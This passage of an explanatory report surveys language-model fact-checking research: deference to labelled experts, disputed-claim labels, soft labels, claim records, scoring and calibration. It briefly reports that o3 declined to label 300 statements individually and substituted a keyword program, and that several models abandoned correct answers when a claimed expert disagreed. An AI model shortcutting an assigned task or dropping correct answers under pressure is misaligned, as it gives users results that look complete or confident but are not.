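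Accuracy also fell as fewer of the individual studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 answered 92.45 per cent of questions correctly when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, but only 41.21 per cent when none did. Expert judgement matters most in this second group, because the reviewers had reasons not to accept the studies' findings as stated.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of this gap. Polzak and colleagues measured agreement by having DeepSeek V3 read each study alone and checking whether its answer matched the review's. If DeepSeek misread a study, that study would count as disagreeing, and the same mistake could also make its final answer wrong. The models also had less information than the reviewers, because they had the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies and abstracts for the rest. Abstracts often leave out the details that would reveal a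 biased trial.

Models have improved a great deal since May 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how today's best models would do. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in somewhat newer models. It took 203 MedEvidence questions with definite answers and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the studies, with substitutes that included made-up words, unrelated drugs, objects such as a SIM card, and poisons such as mustard gas. The nine models tested, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the option of answering "uncertain".

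Without the studies, the models were more likely to answer "uncertain" about the replacements than about the real treatments. Once they had the altered studies, they mostly gave the same answers as before, even for the objects and poisons. When the instructions encouraged scepticism, the replacements raised every model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. Mo and colleagues left out the questions whose correct answer was "uncertain effect", so they did not test whether newer models can identify real scientific uncertainty. But their results suggest that a fact-checker should not rely on a model to detect without help that its evidence is not credible.

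### When a labelled expert disagrees

If models take studies at face value, they may do the same with experts. Tang and Lin (2026) tested this in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, using 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. A model answered each question, then reconsidered its answer under three separate conditions: with no other opinion, after being told that another assistant had given the opposite answer, and after being told that an assistant "specialized in" the subject had done so. The other assistant never gave a reason.

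Changing an answer helps only if the model corrects more mistakes than it creates. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *b* is the rate at which the model changes wrong answers and *h* is the rate at which it changes right ones, accuracy improves only when

*b* / *h* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

For example, if a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and then changes 10 per cent of its right answers, it loses 90 and must correct 90 of its 100 wrong answers to break even. At this level of accuracy, it has to correct wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it changes right ones.

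The table shows what happened when the labelled expert disagreed. Tang and Lin tested the last four models later, on 250 questions and with different prompts, so their results are not directly comparable with those of the first five.

| Model | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
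| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

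Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model that did not lose accuracy. It changed few answers, correcting four wrong ones and abandoning three right ones, so its small gain could easily be due to chance.

The expert label caused only part of the loss in accuracy. GPT-4o-mini changed 10.0 per cent of its correct answers when an unnamed assistant disagreed and 16.9 per cent when the assistant was labelled a specialist. For Claude Sonnet 4, most of the loss came from the disagreement rather than the label. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.4 points more accurate with the label than without it.

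In a stricter test, Tang and Lin gave the unnamed assistant and the specialist the same two-sentence argument. The specialist label still made three models change their answers more often, by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points. The combined effect for the four newest models was smaller, at 2.0 points. But the models did respond to doubts about the expert. Adding "but they may be wrong" cut Claude Sonnet 4's rate of changed answers from 7.8 to 1.4 per cent.

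Tang and Lin also told models to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. Across three models, this instruction reduced the number of correct answers they abandoned from 171 to 76. The instruction helped less when the expert gave an argument, as experts normally do.

### Using source authority as a weight

These results don't justify ignoring expertise. Tang and Lin used only questions with a clear answer and supplied an excerpt meant to settle each one, so an expert's opinion alone could add little. They also accept that it can be rational to give weight to an expert label if it shows how reliable the source is on that kind of question.

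Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time, an expert is right 80 per cent of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. On a yes-or-no question, the system is right and the expert wrong in 18 per cent of cases, and the expert is right and the system wrong in 8 per cent. When they disagree, the system is therefore right about 69 per cent of the time, so it should keep its answer but become less confident. It should switch only if the expert is the more reliable of the two on that kind of question, which a job title rarely shows.

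A source's authority can easily decide a close case. CoVer's reliability score makes up a quarter of each weight. If one of the supporting studies in the invented example had appeared in a more prestigious journal, and the model had raised its reliability score from 0.4 to 0.9, the supporting total would have risen from 2.10 to 2.225. The verdict would have changed from "refuted" to "supported", even though the study's methods and results were the same.

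CoVer's model also receives details of the source while it assesses the evidence. Labels can change how a model responds to identical arguments, so a famous name might also raise the scores for directness and informativeness, and be counted more than once. A fact-checker could hide authors, journals and institutions while the model assesses each study, then add authority as a separate weight that users can see and change. The model may still recognise a well-known paper from its text. If removing the weight changes the verdict, the fact-checker should tell readers that the verdict depends on which sources they trust.

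The case for using a source's authority is stronger on social media, where an anonymous account can pass itself off as a newspaper. Confact's ratings of sources may be one reason it recognised twice as many supported posts as CoVer, though the two systems differ in other ways. For scientific studies, a GRADE-style check for bias is more informative than a journal's reputation, because it examines how the researchers did the work.

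Authority is least useful when respected sources disagree, as the US Surgeon General's office and the National Academies did about limiting children's access to social media. A system that gave one body a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.8 would favor the first, but only because of how someone chose the weights.

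## How a disputed verdict can be recorded and scored

A system can find and weigh evidence on both sides and still lose the disagreement when it records its verdict, because none of the three usual labels represents it. Some researchers have added a fourth label, and others have kept the share of people who chose each label. Databases in genetics and elsewhere store the conflicting positions themselves.

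### Adding a fourth label

*CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and Bulian, 2020) applied FEVER's method to 1,535 real claims about climate change from the internet, each paired with five sentences from Wikipedia. Up to five annotators judged whether each sentence supported the claim, refuted it or gave too little information, and the majority judgement was used. According to *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024), a claim was labelled "disputed" if it had both supporting and refuting sentences.

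This label shows that the evidence conflicts, but not how much is on each side. Four supporting sentences and one refuting sentence give the same result as two of each, so a lopsided case can look evenly split. The label also depends heavily on what the search finds, because one opposing sentence can change "supported" to "disputed", however weak its source.

Later researchers often dropped the disputed claims. *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (2021) excluded them, as Diggelmann and colleagues had done when they tested their own baseline system. This removed about one claim in ten and left 1,381. *Automatic Claim Review for Climate Science via Explanation Generation* (2021) kept only claims with a majority for "supports" or "refutes", and Vinod and Erk made a similar choice in 2026. None of these tests could show whether a system recognises a dispute.

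*AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Its fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", covers both claims on which sources conflict and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context. The claim that more than two hours of social media a day leads to later depression is of the first kind. "An Australian study linked heavy social media use to depressive symptoms" is true, but is of the second kind if the speaker left out the Swedish study. Readers should learn whether the question is open or the speaker cherry-picked the evidence.

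AVeriTeC's quality checks may also have removed some real disputes. A second annotator, who saw only the evidence, gave a separate verdict on each claim. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and if their verdicts differed too, the team discarded the claim. This made the labels more consistent, but claims that divide careful readers are the most likely to fail such a check. In the final dataset, 6 to 8 per cent of claims have the fourth label.

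The team's baseline system judged each piece of evidence separately and returned the fourth label whenever it found both support and opposition. Even when it used the annotators' evidence, only about 10 per cent of the claims it put in this category belonged there. It often misclassified added context as opposition.

### Why systems miss disputed claims

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten set-ups on both datasets. The table gives F1 scores on the fourth label alone for seven of them and for random guessing. SANCTUARY and AIC CTU were the two highest-ranked systems in a 2025 competition based on AVeriTeC.

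| System | Sees evidence? | AVeriTeC | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Word-frequency classifier | No | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| DistilRoBERTa | No | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Longformer | No | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with search | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SANCTUARY | Yes | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| AIC CTU | Yes | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Across all ten set-ups and both datasets, 14 of the 20 scores were below random guessing. Five of the six scores above it came from systems that were given only the wording of the claim. Those systems can't have detected a conflict in the evidence, so they must have learned which kinds of claim tend to get the label.

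The systems' poor results are partly due to the datasets. Usmanova and colleagues point out that AVeriTeC's instructions require annotators to make two decisions under one label, which makes consistent labelling difficult. The Climate-FEVER percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 154 claims, about 15 of them disputed, so small differences between systems mean little.

The Llama models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right verdict on 87 per cent of 63 AVeriTeC claims when it had the annotators' evidence. But a sample of that size would contain only about five claims with the fourth label, and the paper doesn't report a separate score for them.

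Researchers have not since settled on a better set of labels. *VERITRAIL* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) checks whether generated text matches its sources, and uses "inconclusive" both when sources are ambiguous and when they conflict. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) usefully records the date for which each label holds, but settles conflicts between "supported" and "refuted" by majority vote.

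In *ClimateCheck 2026*, Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues (2026) label 4,927 pairs of a climate claim and a scientific abstract, without giving an overall verdict on any claim. This keeps more information than a "disputed" label does, since anyone can count and read the abstracts on each side, but a member of the public would still need someone to draw the conclusion.

### Keeping every annotator's answer

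A soft label records the share of people who chose each verdict. *AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024) gives the example claim "Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK". According to the evidence, people occasionally find these coins in circulation in Britain. Of seven annotators, one thought this supported the claim, two thought it refuted the claim and four chose "neutral". The soft label is therefore 14 per cent supported, 29 per cent refuted and 57 per cent neutral, whereas a majority vote would have recorded only "neutral".

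AmbiFC contains 10,722 claims, which crowd workers made by rewriting yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Other crowd workers then read passages from a relevant Wikipedia page and judged each sentence and each passage against the claim. Two people judged every passage, and three more joined if either of the first two found that it supported or opposed the claim. Annotators could also flag a judgement as uncertain.

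An earlier paper, *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021), used software to settle each disagreement in the same annotations on one label, and dropped the 5 per cent of annotations with the most disagreement. The later work found that on passages that at least one annotator had flagged as unclear, a single label would match only 66.9 per cent of the individual judgements.

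To find out why annotators disagreed, Glockner and colleagues examined 384 examples for six features of language. These features, together with others such as length and negation, explained about 37 per cent of the variation in agreement. Three had the strongest links to disagreement:

- **Vague words:** "can" in the Gibraltar claim could mean "is possible" or "is legal".
- **Missing conditions:** "You cannot have a skunk as a pet" is false in Britain, but the claim doesn't name a country.
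- **Likely but unstated conclusions:** a passage says that most adults have four wisdom teeth, which suggests, without stating it, that having six is rare.

Most of these problems come from the wording of the claim, and a fact-checker can often fix them by specifying its scope. In the 2021 paper, 15 per cent of claims had both supporting and refuting sections, which happened when the answer depended on place or time. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the UK but false in the US. Climate-FEVER's rule would label this claim disputed, although nobody disputes either country's law.

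Glockner and colleagues then trained language models to predict the annotators' answers and scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the predicted share for each answer matched the actual share. A model trained on single labels scored 0.760, and one trained on the full shares scored 0.826. Including unclear passages in the training data raised the score on such passages from 0.642 to 0.751 and lowered the score on clear ones only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.905.

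Of the three answers, the model predicted the share for "refuting" most accurately, probably because annotators seldom chose it and the model usually gave it a low share. The predicted share was off by an average of 4 percentage points when no annotator had chosen "refuting" and 19 points when at least one had. A fact-checker with this weakness could understate opposition, and a minority view is the main thing a soft label should preserve.

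### Annotators are not experts

AmbiFC's percentages describe how crowd workers read a passage, not how experts judge the claim. Five annotators would probably agree that an abstract of the Melbourne study supports a link between heavy use and later symptoms, even though researchers who know the Swedish study disagree about the link itself. Annotators can also split over the word "can" when British bankers would all give the same answer about Gibraltar's coins.

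A system trained on AmbiFC might report "60 per cent supported, 40 per cent refuted" for the depression claim. A reader could easily mistake this for a poll of psychiatrists, when it is a prediction of how a handful of crowd workers would interpret one passage. Every soft label should therefore come with the group it describes, the number of people in it and the question they answered. If the figures are a model's own probabilities, they should be labelled as such instead. A reader would still need the studies to see why people disagree.

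### What existing databases can record

Journalists already publish verdicts in a machine-readable format called ClaimReview. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work by Google and the Duke Reporters' Lab in 2015. A fact-checker adds a short block of code to an article so that search engines and apps can find the verdict. ClaimReview highlighted fact-checks from organisations including PolitiFact, Spain's Maldita and Argentina's Chequeado (Poynter, 2025). Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) describes it as probably the largest structured-data project in journalism.

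Google's *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data* shows a sample entry for the claim "The world is flat". The entry gives the organisation that made the claim, the organisation that checked it and the relevant dates. It rates the claim 1 on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with the text "False".

A scale from worst to best has no position for a dispute. A fact-checker who gave the depression claim 3 out of 5 would rate it the same as a claim that is half true. Google's guide warns that the values in between can differ subtly from one fact-checker to another. When Saju and colleagues combined 61,514 claims in 30 languages, they handled these differences by sorting all the verdicts into five labels from "false" to "true", with none for disputed claims or insufficient evidence.

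ClaimReview can still record a disputed verdict accurately. Google's guide requires a text rating but only recommends a numeric one, so a fact-checker can write "Disputed: large studies conflict" and leave the number out. The format also has a field for explaining the rating. The definition reproduced on MetaCPAN, a software archive, suggests one or two sentences on what led to the conclusion.

Fewer readers now see these entries. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removes datePublished Property From Fact Check Structured Data* (2022) reported that Google had dropped a date field from its guide because its fact-check display did not use dates. In June 2025, Google announced that it would phase out the ClaimReview display in its search results (Google, 2025). The format still works elsewhere, and researchers still use the data.

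Wikidata, the database that supplies facts to many Wikipedia pages, can hold contradictory statements. Editors give each statement one of three ranks. "Preferred" marks the most current or most widely accepted statement, "normal" is the default, and "deprecated" marks statements that editors know to be wrong or that experts have abandoned. Editors can also attach references and a qualifier called "statement disputed by". They could enter "social media use causes depression" at normal rank, cite a study in support, and name Christopher Ferguson as someone who disputes it.

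The qualifier identifies an opponent but doesn't show how many others agree with that person, so one person's objection can look much like an objection shared by half a profession. Ranks can also hide a dispute, because Wikidata's simplest queries return only the highest-ranked statements. Once an editor marks one statement as preferred, competing statements no longer appear in the results.

ClinVar, a database run by the US National Institutes of Health, is a better model for scientific claims. Laboratories submit judgements on whether a genetic variant causes disease, usually on a five-step scale from "benign" to "pathogenic" with "uncertain significance" in the middle. When laboratories that state their criteria disagree, ClinVar displays "conflicting classifications of pathogenicity" and how many laboratories gave each answer. If they all find the evidence inconclusive, it displays "uncertain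 significance". A fact-checker should likewise distinguish a dispute from a lack of evidence.

ClinVar also gives each result a review status of zero to four stars. One star means that a single laboratory stated its criteria, or that several did but disagreed. Two stars mean that several did and agreed, three that an expert panel reviewed the variant, and four that the result comes from a practice guideline. The stars describe how much checking a result has had, not the probability that it is right.

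ClinVar applies the same conflict label when one laboratory calls a variant pathogenic and another calls it either benign or uncertain. The number of submissions for each classification lets a reader tell these cases apart. An expert panel's classification replaces the conflict label in the headline result, but the individual submissions stay visible underneath.

### A complete record for the depression claim

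A fact-checker's claim record can combine ClaimReview's claim details, Wikidata's named opponents and ClinVar's counts. The record below covers the disputed part of the depression claim. Its search details and system confidence are invented, and the other entries use evidence from earlier sections.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as published | Social media use causes depression in teenagers |
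| Claim checked | Teenagers who use social media for more than two hours a day have more depressive symptoms in later years than those who use it less |
| Scope | Ages 12 to 18; time on any platform; symptoms one to five years later |
| Related records | Heavier users report more symptoms (supported); cutting down reduces symptoms in healthy teenagers (insufficient evidence) |
| Evidence for | Melbourne, 1,195 people: about six more cases of high symptoms per 100 after a year, compared with under an hour a day |
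| Evidence against | Sweden, more than 3,000 people over five years: time spent did not predict later mental health after adjustment |
| Evidence certainty | Very low (the system's own estimate using GRADE): observational studies start at low, and the unexplained conflict takes off one level |
| Expert agreement | No survey found on this claim. On the overall effect on adolescents' mental health, Capraro's panel answered: negative 26%, positive 4%, depends on context 66.7% |
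| Named positions | Ferguson: time spent predicts "basically zero" once other factors are controlled for. After Babel: social media is harmful |
| Claim probability | Blank, because no source gives one |
| Verdict | Disputed |
| Reason for verdict | Two large studies conflict and nobody has shown that either is wrong |
| System confidence | 70% that "disputed" is the right label |
| Search | Medical, psychology and economics databases; queries for the claim, for no effect and for depression leading to heavier use |
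| Dates | Search and verdict: 5 December 2026 |
| What could change the verdict | A new analysis of both studies with the same outcome and the same adjustments |

The record keeps the published claim next to the narrower one because the verdict applies only to the narrower claim. Without both, a reader might think "disputed" also applies to the correlation, which few researchers question. The related records give the verdicts on the other parts of the published claim.

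The probability is blank because entering 50 per cent would suggest that someone had estimated it. The expert figures appear with the question the panel answered because a reader could otherwise take 26 per cent as the share of experts who believe that heavy use leads to depression.

The two evidence entries also show that the conflict may be smaller than it looks. The Melbourne result concerns depressive symptoms after one year, while the Swedish study followed mental health more broadly for five years. Both results could be correct if heavy use has a short-lived effect, a possibility that a label or percentage would hide.

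A system can shorten this record for the simpler formats. It could send "Disputed: two large studies conflict" to ClaimReview, or "not enough information" to software that accepts only three labels, but neither contains enough detail to rebuild the full record. Keeping the dates also makes it possible to show what changed in later versions.

### Scoring an answer when experts disagree

Developers usually test a fact-checker by counting how often its verdict matches one correct label. If experts disagree about a claim, this method can reward false certainty. Suppose five of ten experts choose "supported", four choose "refuted" and one chooses "insufficient evidence", and the test stores only the most common answer. A system that returns "supported" with complete certainty gets full marks. A system that reports the exact split can score no higher, and one that answers "disputed" scores zero.

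The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes account of the probabilities. For each possible verdict, it subtracts the target share *q* from the system's probability *p* and squares the result. It then adds up the squares:

(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + (*p*₃ − *q*₃)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The target is usually a single label, which gives the correct verdict a share of 1 and the others 0. But a tester can instead use the experts' actual shares, which are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in this example. The system that is certain of "supported" then scores (1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.4)² + (0 − 0.1)² = 0.42.

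| System's probabilities (supported, refuted, insufficient) | Matches majority label? | Brier score against majority label | Brier score against all ten experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Yes | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.2 | Yes | 0.465 | 0.015 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | No | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | Tie | 0.667 | 0.087 |

The certain system gets a perfect score against the majority label but comes last against all ten experts, behind even a system that gives every verdict the same probability. The third system gets no credit for accuracy, although each of its probabilities is within 0.1 of the share of experts who chose that verdict. The formula and the target both have to change, because a Brier score against a forced label still favours certainty.

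Another common measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplies each expert share by the logarithm of its ratio to the system's probability, and adds the results. The certain system's score is infinite because it assigned zero probability to a verdict that four experts chose. An infinite penalty is useful if ruling out a serious position is the worst mistake a system can make. But a single eccentric expert could make an otherwise good system's score infinite, so testers often stop systems from answering exactly 0.

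Glockner and colleagues' main measure adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, halves the total and subtracts it from 1. The certain system scores 0.5, and the second and third systems both score 0.9. Glockner and colleagues also compare how divided the system is with how divided the annotators are. This comparison is not enough by itself, because the third system is exactly as divided as the experts but has swapped the larger and smaller camps.

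Accuracy on AVeriTeC reveals little about how well a system handles disputed claims. In Usmanova and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B with search got 70.8 per cent of verdicts right without correctly identifying a single claim with the fourth label. SANCTUARY identified some of them and got 70.9 per cent. So few claims have that label that ignoring it barely lowers accuracy. Usmanova and colleagues recommend reporting a separate score for each label, which would show the difference between the two systems. If a dataset leaves out disputed claims, no scoring method can penalise a system for being certain about them.

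Scoring against experts rewards a system for reproducing expert opinion, including any errors the experts share, and does not measure calibration. Small panels also make poor targets. If half of all experts in a large field accept a claim, the share who accept it in a random panel of ten will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. With a panel that small, the gap of 0.005 between the second and third systems in the table would mean very little.

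## What the system's confidence score measures

The claim record for the depression claim lists the system's confidence that "disputed" is the right label as 70 per cent. Developers have three common ways of producing such a number. Each gives the probability of a different event, usually something other than the claim being true.

### Where the number comes from

Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the verdict is a single token, software can read off the probability of "disputed", usually after rescaling so that the probabilities of the permitted verdicts add up to 1. A verdict such as "insufficient evidence" takes several tokens, and multiplying their probabilities would make longer labels look less likely. For numerical scores, *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026)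 uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6.

This score can mislead when the model reasons in writing first. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, point out that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" becomes much more likely, even if the reasoning was doubtful. In a variant of the method, the software asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probability of the reply "True". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes how to add up the probabilities of different spellings of that reply, such as "True" and "TRUE".

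The second way is to ask the model for a number, whose meaning depends on the question. For the depression claim, a model might reasonably give a 50 per cent chance that the claim is true and a 90 per cent chance that "disputed" is the right verdict. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses "confidence" for the probability that evidence supports a claim, which also differs from the probability that the software chose the right label.

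The third way is to run the same prompt many times, with some randomness, and count how often each verdict comes up. Developers can also run the prompt on several models.

| Source | How it produces "70%" | What the number estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The word "disputed" has a probability of 0.7 | The chance that the model writes "disputed" next |
| Stated confidence | The model writes "70%" | Whatever the prompt asked about |
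| Repeated samples | 14 of 20 runs return "disputed" | The chance that another run returns "disputed" |
| Several models | 7 of 10 models return "disputed" | The chance that another, similar model returns "disputed" |

Some systems combine several signals into one confidence score. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) combines token probabilities with a check for contradictions in the model's reasoning. A combined score may be a better guide to errors, but it can't be read as a probability until someone has compared it with how often the system's verdicts are correct.

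All these scores can miss ambiguity in the claim. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models tend to pick one reading of an ambiguous question and answer it with apparent confidence. A model that takes "social media use" to mean hours per day could return the same verdict in all 20 runs, giving a score of 100 per cent even though the claim has other readings.

### How to check whether the number is right

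A system is well calibrated if its verdicts are right about as often as its confidence implies, so that about 80 of every 100 verdicts given at 80 per cent confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a system falls short of this. Testers sort verdicts into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

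ECE = sum over groups of (verdicts in group ÷ all verdicts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a fact-checker has given 100 verdicts.

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 11 percentage points. The system's average confidence is 81 per cent and its overall accuracy is 74 per cent. The difference is only 7 points because underconfidence in the last group partly cancels the overconfidence in the other two.

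A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. If the same system attached "74%" to every verdict, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell which verdicts to doubt. Testers therefore also measure how often a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give a result of 0.5. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, ran this test on medical exam questions with a small model, Qwen3-8B. The result was 0.68 for agreement among eight samples, 0.60 for the probability of "True" and 0.59 for stated confidence. It was 0.40 for the average token probability of the whole response, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones.

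Michael and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and gave the probability that the guess was within a set number of years. For a margin of one year, they gave 34.2 per cent on average, while the true figure was 9.6 per cent. For a margin of 20 years, they gave 80.5 per cent, while the true figure was 92.0 per cent. Models trained to reason before answering did much better on this task, with an average expected calibration error of 3.7 percentage points against 15.0 for the others.

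If developers calibrate a fact-checker mostly on settled claims, its confidence scores will probably be too high for disputed claims, which are harder. Checking this requires many claims known to be disputed, which most datasets lack.

### A sure system and an unsettled question

System confidence and the state of the science can vary independently, which gives four combinations. The percentages below are invented.

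| | The science is settled | The science is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is sure of its verdict** | "The world is flat": refuted, 99% | "More than two hours of social media a day leads to later depression": disputed, 95%, because the search found large studies on both sides |
| **The system is unsure of its verdict** | "Humans are warming the climate": supported, 45%, because the search failed and returned two unrelated pages | The same depression claim: disputed, 45%, because the search found only the abstracts and the system can't tell whether the studies measured the same thing |

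The 45 per cent confidence in the climate verdict reflects a software fault that a second search would probably fix. The 95 per cent confidence in the first depression verdict means the software is working well, even though researchers haven't answered the question. If a website shows only the percentages, readers may conclude that the depression claim is better established than human-caused warming.

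A system that can return only "supported" or "refuted" makes this worse. It cannot give a high confidence score to the verdict "disputed", so it can show a real dispute only as low confidence, which is also how it shows a failed search.

### Can models reproduce experts' own confidence?

A fact-checker also needs to judge how certain the science is. Lacombe and colleagues tested whether models can do this by hiding the confidence labels on IPCC statements and asking the models to choose the original label from low, medium, high or very high confidence. They set aside 300 of the 8,094 statements in their dataset for testing, and corrected or clarified the wording of those 300 by hand where necessary.

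| Who or what assigned the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search | 88.3% |
| A small classifier trained on the other 7,794 statements | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| A short program written by OpenAI's o3 | 40.7% |
| Three people who were not climate experts | 36.2% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

Some of this accuracy comes from wording alone. The model o3 declined to label all 300 statements one by one and eventually wrote a program that searched for certain words, labeling sentences with "very likely" as "high" and those with "suggest" as "medium". The program used no information about the climate, yet it was more accurate than the three people. The trained classifier was much smaller than the other models but more accurate than all those that worked without search.

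Nearly all the models rated statements too high on average, especially those that the IPCC had labelled low or medium. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model that mislabels a "low" statement can only err upwards. The average error across all statements is a fairer measure, and it varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.07 of a level too high without search, and Llama 3 70B was 0.44 too high.

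Lacombe and colleagues also varied the number of tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use to reason before answering. Its accuracy was 41.7 per cent with no reasoning, peaked at 45.0 with a limit of 192 tokens, fell to 35.7 at 768 and returned to 41.7 at the maximum of 24,576. Its overconfidence, on their measure, rose from 6 to 21.3 per cent as the limit went from 0 to 384 tokens. They conclude that longer reasoning harms calibration. But they varied the limit for only one model, and with 300 statements each accuracy figure has a margin of error of almost six points. The early gain in accuracy could be due to chance, though the later fall is harder to explain that way.

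Michael and colleagues' finding that reasoning models are better calibrated doesn't contradict this, because they compared models' confidence with how often their answers were right. The IPCC test measures whether models can predict a label that a committee chose.

The second test used the 1,053 IARC classifications. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 66.9 per cent right without reasoning and about 62 per cent with it. The higher scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "Group 3" would get about 47 per cent right.

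### Did the search simply find the label?

The jump from 48.7 to 89.3 per cent would be very important if it showed that models can grade evidence once they have it. Lacombe and colleagues interpret it in roughly this way, and conclude that lack of access to evidence limits models more than weak reasoning does.

A simpler explanation is that the search found the labels. The statements come from public IPCC reports, which print the label in brackets at the end of the sentence, and the labelled dataset is also public, so searching for a statement can return its label. Lacombe and colleagues don't report blocking those sources or checking which pages the searches returned. If the search found the label for 79 per cent of the statements, and the model did no better than before on the rest, its accuracy would be 89.3 per cent without any improvement in judging evidence.

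This kind of leak happens in other tests. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds: the search leads to a site that hosts the test, it returns the question's wording or source, or it returns the question together with the answer. The IPCC reports would be a case of the third. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, an agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions and got about 97 per cent of those right. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another exam. Leaks raised overall scores by at most about 4 per cent, so they don't explain every gain from search. They could matter more with the IPCC reports, because the first document a search is likely to find prints the answers next to the questions, which is not true for most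 exam questions.

Memory may also have helped the models that worked without search. In 2023, Lacombe and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings on the first of the three IPCC reports, published before its training data ended, with its ratings on the two published afterwards. They measured how much the model's average rating rose for each one-level rise in the experts' label, so a perfect model would score 1. GPT-3.5 scored 0.44 on the earlier report and 0.19 on the later two. The reports cover different subjects, which may explain some of the gap, but recall is a likely cause.

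Finding an existing label is useful to a fact-checker, but it shows very little about how a system would grade the depression claim, which has no such label. A better test would block access to the IPCC's website and all copies of the reports, or use statements from a report that the IPCC hasn't published yet.

### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the IPCC test on models released in 2026. In the closest recent test, reported in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 openly available models to grade the evidence behind medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Six gave unusable answers when they had no examples to follow. The median accuracy of the other 16 was 22.2 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activity reached about 47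 per cent, which suggests that this activity contained information missing from the models' answers.

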